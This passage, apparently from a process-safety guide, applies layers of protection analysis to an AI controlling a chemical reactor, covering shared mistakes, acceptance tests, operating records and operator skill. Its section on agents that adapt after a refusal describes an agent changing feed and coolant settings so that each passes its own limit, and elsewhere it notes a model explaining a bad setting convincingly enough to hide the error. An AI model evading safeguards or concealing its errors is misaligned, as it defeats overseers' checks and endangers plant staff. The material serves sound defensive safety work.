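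accidents a year = f × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × PFD₃ × …

where f, the number of times a year that the cause occurs, is the only term with a unit. An analyst who multiplied f by the trip's 0.01 failures a year, instead of by its PFD, would get a meaningless result in accidents "per year squared".

A layer counts only if it is independent of the other layers. It must also be independent of the cause of the accident, according to HSL (2016), the laboratory of Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). The reactor therefore has fewer layers than safeguards. Its setpoint limits, programmed interlocks and fallback controller all run in ordinary controllers, so they share a single factor of 0.1. The operator's response to the alarm gets no credit, because there is too little time for it and the shift was already counted when it reviewed the proposal. Bridges and colleagues allow an analyst to count each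 work group, such as one shift, only once in a scenario.

### Three calculations for the reactor

All the inputs in this table are assumptions.

| | Working safeguards | No effective review | Shared mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe proposals a year | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Reviewer misses | 1 in 10 | All | 1 in 10 |
| Limits fail | 1 time in 10 | 1 time in 10 | 1 time in 10, and always for 1% of approved errors |
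| Trip | PFD of 0.005 | Fails to stop 0.0080 accidents a year | PFD of 0.005, and always fails for the same 1% |
| Relief valve | PFD of 0.01 | PFD of 0.01 | PFD of 0.01 |
| Accidents a year | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | About 10⁻⁴ |

With working safeguards, the calculation is a plain product:

10 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 5 × 10⁻⁶

or one accident in 200,000 years.

Without effective review, the AI makes five times as many unsafe proposals, or 50 a year, and the reviewer approves them all. The limits stop nine in ten, which leaves five demands a year on the trip. Multiplying that rate by the trip's PFD would overstate the risk, so the table uses the 0.0080 a year from the earlier calculation for frequent demands. Multiplying this by the relief valve's 0.01 gives 8 × 10⁻⁵ a year, 16 times the rate with working safeguards. Bridges and colleagues offer a quicker method for a layer that has to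 act more than twice as often as staff test it. The analyst ignores the demand rate and starts from the layer's own failure rate, here 0.01 a year. Multiplying that by the relief valve's 0.01 gives a slightly more cautious 10⁻⁴ a year.

Demands on the trip rose fifty-fold in that example, but accidents rose only sixteen-fold, because the trip can't let through more accidents than it has hidden failures. A shared mistake gets around that ceiling. Imagine that the AI also drafted the setpoint limits and the trip temperature, and that it underestimated how fast the reaction speeds up. The same false figure could lead it to propose unsafe settings, to draft limits that permit them, and to choose a trip temperature too high to stop the reaction in time. The reviewer approves one unsafe proposal a year. If 1% of those share a mistake with the limits and the trip, that path alone adds

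1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴

accidents a year, 20 times the original total.

Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, a study of the protection systems at the Large Hadron Collider, gives a general form for two layers with a common cause:

P = q_c + (1 − q_c) · q₁ · q₂

where q_c is the chance that the common cause defeats both layers, and q₁ and q₂ are the chances that each fails by itself. With q_c at 0.01, the reactor's limits and trip both fail about once in 95 occasions instead of once in 2,000. A common cause that affected only one approved error in 2,000 would still double the accident rate.

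Better equipment would hardly help, since a trip with a tenth of the PFD would lower the total with a shared mistake only from 1.05 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.005 × 10⁻⁴. The owner would do better to have engineers derive the limits and trip values from the hazard study without seeing the AI's draft. Sakharov notes that layers built on different technologies can still depend on the same configuration procedure. Even a hardwired trip with a different make of thermometer would share the AI's mistake if the AI had chosen the trip temperature.

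The effects of the two problems also multiply. If the AI made 50 unsafe proposals, the reviewer approved them all, and 1% shared a mistake with the limits and trip, the reactor would have about 5 × 10⁻³ accidents a year, or one every 200 years. That is a thousand times the rate with working safeguards.

AI errors are only one cause of overheating. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) describes applying LOPA to each cause of the same hazard. Before the AI was added, the reactor needed its trip about once every two years, which gives 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ accidents a year. An AI with working safeguards raises that to about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, or less if it keeps the reactor steadier than the operators did.

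### How far to trust the totals

Bridges and colleagues say that any of these inputs could be wrong by a factor of 10. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel, but the researchers expect the inputs to drift in the same direction, because the same management systems control the reliability of both equipment and people. If all five numbers used to calculate the 5 × 10⁻⁶ figure are twice as bad as assumed, the accident rate is about 25 times as high.

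Bridges and colleagues support this with a comparison from nuclear power. Applicants for reactor licences had to show a risk of about one core meltdown per million reactor-years. At that rate, the roughly 9,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide should have produced 0.009 meltdowns. They count five published meltdowns, more than 500 times that number, and three more in countries without open press reporting. The comparison is rough because it pools reactors of different designs and countries, and readers cannot check the three unpublished cases. Still, differences between reactors seem unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

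They conclude that a calculated risk below 10⁻⁴ a year is "meaningless and not supportable", because shared human errors very probably outweigh everything else at that level, though they concede that they can't prove how fast the uncertainty grows. If they are right, an owner could calculate that the reactor meets a target of 10⁻⁵ a year but could never confirm the result. Comparisons between designs are more reliable. For example, the relief valve's PFD appears in all three of the reactor's totals, so an error in it leaves the ratios of 16 and 20 almost unchanged.

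That PFD is an example of an optimistic input. It covers the whole path the gas takes, including any isolation valve that a maintenance worker might leave closed. Several companies found that a relief valve fails between 0.1% and 2% of the time, but that workers had left the isolation valve closed between 1% and 4% of the time, even with a tag on it. Sites with such valves should therefore use a PFD of 0.1 until an independent audit shows that workers leave them closed less than 0.5% of the time, or until they install something more reliable, such as a three-way valve that always leaves one path open. If the reactor's relief valve has an ordinary isolation valve, all three totals are ten times too low.

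The number of unsafe proposals is probably the weakest input. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023) took its AI failure probabilities from expert judgement and OREDA, a database of equipment failures. They include 10.5% to 21.5% for a sensor failure and about 4.7% for the control logic unit, but none covers a working model that gives a wrong answer. An owner has to estimate that rate from the site's own trials.

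LOPA studies have often handled such inputs poorly. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined in detail seven of the studies of fuel-tank overfilling that depot operators sent to HSE after the Buncefield explosion. Most contained inappropriate or very uncertain data, and only one tested how much the result depended on an assumption. Some analysts had split a cause into several steps, given each step its own error probability and assumed that the steps were independent, which can make the cause look unrealistically rare. The reviewers relied only on the documents and took them at face value, so they may have misjudged some sites.

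An AI model's errors can also be linked, so multiplying their separate probabilities can understate the risk. A model that has misread a sensor will probably choose a bad setting as a result and explain it convincingly, which hides the problem. If an analyst estimated a 1 in 10 chance of each of these three failures and multiplied them, the answer of 1 in 1,000 would be too low.

Multiplying by the share of the time in which an error could do harm is also a mistake. In an example from Bridges and colleagues, a batch reaction can run away only during two critical hours out of eight, but counting only those two hours is wrong because the cooling may have failed earlier without anyone noticing. Similarly, a wrong limit that an agent wrote in March will still be in the controller during a critical hour in June.

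### Agents that adapt after a refusal

The LOPA product treats unsafe proposals as independent random events, each with the same chance of getting through, but an agent that responds to refusals does not behave that way. With ten independent attempts at each task, the reviewer's factor rises from 0.1 to the 0.65 calculated earlier for retries, and the total with working safeguards rises to about 3 × 10⁻⁵.

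The agent's attempts may also concentrate on changes that the limits don't catch. If the controller refuses a setpoint above 155 °C, an agent trying to raise production could increase the feed and lower the coolant ceiling instead, and each change might pass its own limit. The agent can do this without intending to defeat a safeguard, as long as it has a goal and another way to pursue it.

*Cyber LOPA (2020)* handles a similar problem in security by listing a security failure of the basic process control system as a separate cause of accidents, alongside physical faults. An analyst could also list an agent that works around refusals as a separate cause, and give no credit to any check whose refusals the agent can observe and respond to. On the reactor, all ten unsafe proposals a year would then reach the trip, and the accident rate would be about 9 × 10⁻⁵.

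Even a thousand such proposals a year could not push the rate above

0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴

where the first number is the trip's dangerous failures a year and the second is the relief valve's PFD. This ceiling does not depend on how good or how persistent the agent is. But it holds only if the agent cannot affect the trip, the relief valve or the maintenance of either, if staff repair the trip after each failure, and if the designers allowed for the accident in question. Locking the agent out after a refusal justifies some credit for the reviewer again, because it leaves one attempt per task.

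### Acceptance tests before the AI goes live

Owners can replace some of the assumed inputs with measurements before the AI controls anything. CISA and its partners recommend starting with simple tests on separate equipment, then moving to realistic hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which real controllers run a simulated process. They advise further testing in the live plant only after the AI has performed well enough in these earlier tests.

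To test how the system handles wrong AI outputs, engineers send the controllers the worst values from the tracing exercise, singly and in combination, as well as values that are late, frozen or in the wrong units. They should then switch off the outer safeguards one at a time and repeat the tests. Otherwise the setpoint limits will block almost everything, and nobody will find out whether the fallback controller works. The tests need to vary, because a fixed software rule gives the same answer to the same command every time, and sending that command 29 times proves little.

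To test the loss of the AI, the engineers separately cut its power, disconnect its network, and leave it running but stuck on its last answer. They should run these tests at an awkward moment, such as when the AI has set a low coolant ceiling. The reactor passes if it reaches its preset values without tripping.

**Hardware-in-the-loop trials.** These measure delays that a software simulation can only assume. Sakharov breaks a protection system's response time into the time for detection, logic, communication, movement of the equipment and the physical effect. Together they have to be shorter than the time available. The reactor's fallback switches at 167 °C and has to take effect within two minutes. If the real valve adds 30 seconds, the contents could already be at 170 °C when the switch acts, and would then peak at

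170 + (3 × 2.5) + 4 = 181.5 °C

so the reactor would trip. A test that stopped at the switch's decision would miss this.

During a **record-only period**, the AI receives live readings and the system logs its outputs, but nothing in the plant uses them. If unsafe outputs occur at random, a site needs about 110 days without an unsafe output to show with 95% confidence that they occur fewer than ten times a year. An AI that recommends values every five minutes produces over 31,000 recommendations in that time, so a simulation has to screen them and pass the doubtful ones to engineers.

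However long a record-only period lasts, the AI never has to deal with conditions that its own choices created, because the operators are still running the plant. The period may also contain no emergencies. Replaying past faults, as Yokogawa did before its trial at Yokkaichi, helps with the second problem but not the first.

Passing a benchmark does not replace any of these tests. Misra and colleagues state that no ADMITBench result is permission to deploy a controller, and that a site still needs its own engineering review, operator training and a person accountable for approval.

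### The operating record

Once the AI is live, the plant's records can show whether the calculation still fits. The table gives the average number of events per year predicted by each of the three calculations.

| Event caused by an AI error | Working safeguards | No effective review | Shared mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer refuses an unsafe proposal | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Limits block an unsafe command | 0.9 | 45 | 0.9 |
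| Reactor reaches its trip | 0.1 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Relief valve has to open | Once in 2,000 years | Once in 125 years | Once in 95 years |

A fall in refusals from nine to zero could mean that the AI has improved or that the reviewer has stopped checking. The number of blocked commands helps to distinguish the two, because the limits would block fewer commands if the AI had improved and more if the reviewer had stopped checking. If the safeguards are working, the chance of four or more blocked commands in a year is about 1%, so four should prompt an investigation. That warning would probably come long before an accident.

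A shared mistake produces no such warning, because the first three rows are the same as with working safeguards and the relief valve might not have to open for a century. Owners therefore cannot rely on monitoring to find a common cause, so someone has to look for it in the design by checking who or what produced each limit.

Records can reveal some overlap between the reviewer and the limits. The limits never receive a proposal that the reviewer refuses, so engineers should test refused proposals against the limits afterwards. If the limits would have passed five of the nine refused proposals, their assumed PFD of 0.1 is almost certainly too low. Misra and colleagues similarly distinguish the first check that a proposal fails from the full set of checks it fails.

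Each entry in the record should include the action the AI proposed, its diagnosis, the readings it relied on, its authority at the time and the available fallback, all of which ADMITBench calls for. The entry should also include the model version and, for a model with built-in randomness, the random seed if the vendor provides it. Without these details, engineers may be unable to reproduce an error.

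The record should also include the hours the trip spends in bypass, because they raise its PFD. Bridges and colleagues warn that the usual calculation for a safety instrumented system covers only the instruments, not human errors such as a forgotten bypass. In a year with the 30-day bypass from the earlier example, the accident rate with working safeguards would be about 9 × 10⁻⁵, nearly as high as with a shared mistake.

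Bridges and colleagues would count any event that reaches the last one or two layers as a near miss, along with any layer that staff find has failed. They estimate there should be 20 to 100 near-miss reports for every loss, but the industry files about two. A site that reported its AI errors at the industry's rate would learn very little from them. The missing reports would also make its safeguards look better than they are, since a failure that someone finds and fixes in time still counts towards the PFD.

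### Changes that reopen the analysis

Management of change is a plant's procedure for reviewing alterations before making them. Process engineers habitually apply it to pumps and pipes, but the people who maintain an AI system may regard an update as routine. The procedure should therefore name the AI changes that need a review.

| Change | What it can alter in the calculation | What to repeat |
| --- | --- | --- |
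| New model version | The number of unsafe proposals, and how easily a reviewer recognises them | Record-only period and planted errors |
| New tool for an agent | Adds a path from the AI to the plant | Tracing and injected wrong outputs |
| New write permission | May remove a layer, or let one mistake affect several | Search for common causes, then the calculation |
| Closed-loop control in place of approval | Removes the reviewer | The calculation and the loss-of-AI test |
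| New site | Every input | The whole analysis |

If closed-loop control replaces approval, no reviewer screens the AI's ten unsafe proposals a year. Demands on the trip rise from one in ten years to one a year, and the accident rate rises from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to about 4 × 10⁻⁵. The owner may accept this or tighten the limits to compensate, but either way someone has to do the calculation before the change.

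Frequent updates make the evidence hard to gather, because each new version starts with no record. If a vendor replaces the model every month, each version gets at most 30 days of record-only operation, which can rule out only rates above about 36 unsafe outputs a year. The owner can rely mainly on safeguards that work the same way whichever model is running, or can insist on keeping each version for longer, though that may delay fixes for known errors. CISA and its partners want vendors to tell owners when they find signs that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Owners should also require by contract that no update takes effect without their agreement.

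Some changes happen without anyone deciding to make them. The AI's unsafe proposals might climb from 10 to 50 a year as the plant ages, or the operators might lose a colleague and have less time for reviews. The analysis should therefore be reopened automatically when the operating record reaches set thresholds, such as four blocked unsafe commands in a year or one trip caused by an AI error.

A full LOPA study for every AI output would be excessive. Bridges and colleagues expected analysts to use LOPA on 1% to 5% of the accident scenarios that a hazard study finds, and complain that companies waste effort by using it on all of them. For the reactor, LOPA makes sense for errors that could open the relief valve, but not for a wrong maintenance forecast that only wastes a bearing.

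### Keeping the skill to run the plant by hand

The calculation assumes that the reviewer catches nine in ten unsafe proposals, which requires someone who knows how the reactor behaves. If operators lose that knowledge and start to miss three in ten, the accident rate nearly triples. The plant also needs people who can run the reactor when the AI is out of service.

CISA and its partners give no measurements of how quickly or how far reliance on AI erodes manual skill. At Buncefield, supervisors relied heavily on a single tank-gauging computer with no backup, according to Human Factors 101's *Buncefield 11 December 2005*. This is evidence that they depended on one system, but it doesn't show that they had lost any skill. With so little evidence, a site should measure its own operators' manual skills rather than assume the loss is severe or negligible.

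The agencies also suggest that human oversight keeps people in practice. It plausibly does so for their judgement, but approving a proposed coolant ceiling gives an operator no practice in choosing one.

Unplanned outages do not provide enough practice either. Take a site with 12 operators, one on each shift, where the AI fails for one shift a month. Each operator would run the reactor by hand once a year on average. But if the outages fall at random, the chance that a particular operator gets none in a year is

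(11/12)¹² ≈ 0.35

so about four of the 12 would go the whole year without practice. For this reason, the site should record the time since manual operation for each person. The plant's own figure could look healthy while some operators had not touched the controls for years.

Scheduled drills spread the practice evenly. If each operator runs the reactor without the AI for one shift every three months, the site needs 48 drill shifts out of 730 a year and gives up about 7% of the AI's savings. Drills during normal operation should include taking over from settings the AI chose. Operators can practise emergencies on a simulator, including one in which the main thermometer reads 20 °C too low. CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as separate temperature or vibration sensors, or their own senses.

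Drills also produce the data that the calculation lacks. Bridges and colleagues find that most companies have inspection and test programmes for their equipment but none for how people respond to critical alarms. A site that times its drills can see whether each operator is getting slower from year to year. An operator who can no longer hold the reactor at 150 °C by hand should not count as a reviewer of the AI's proposals until they have retrained.
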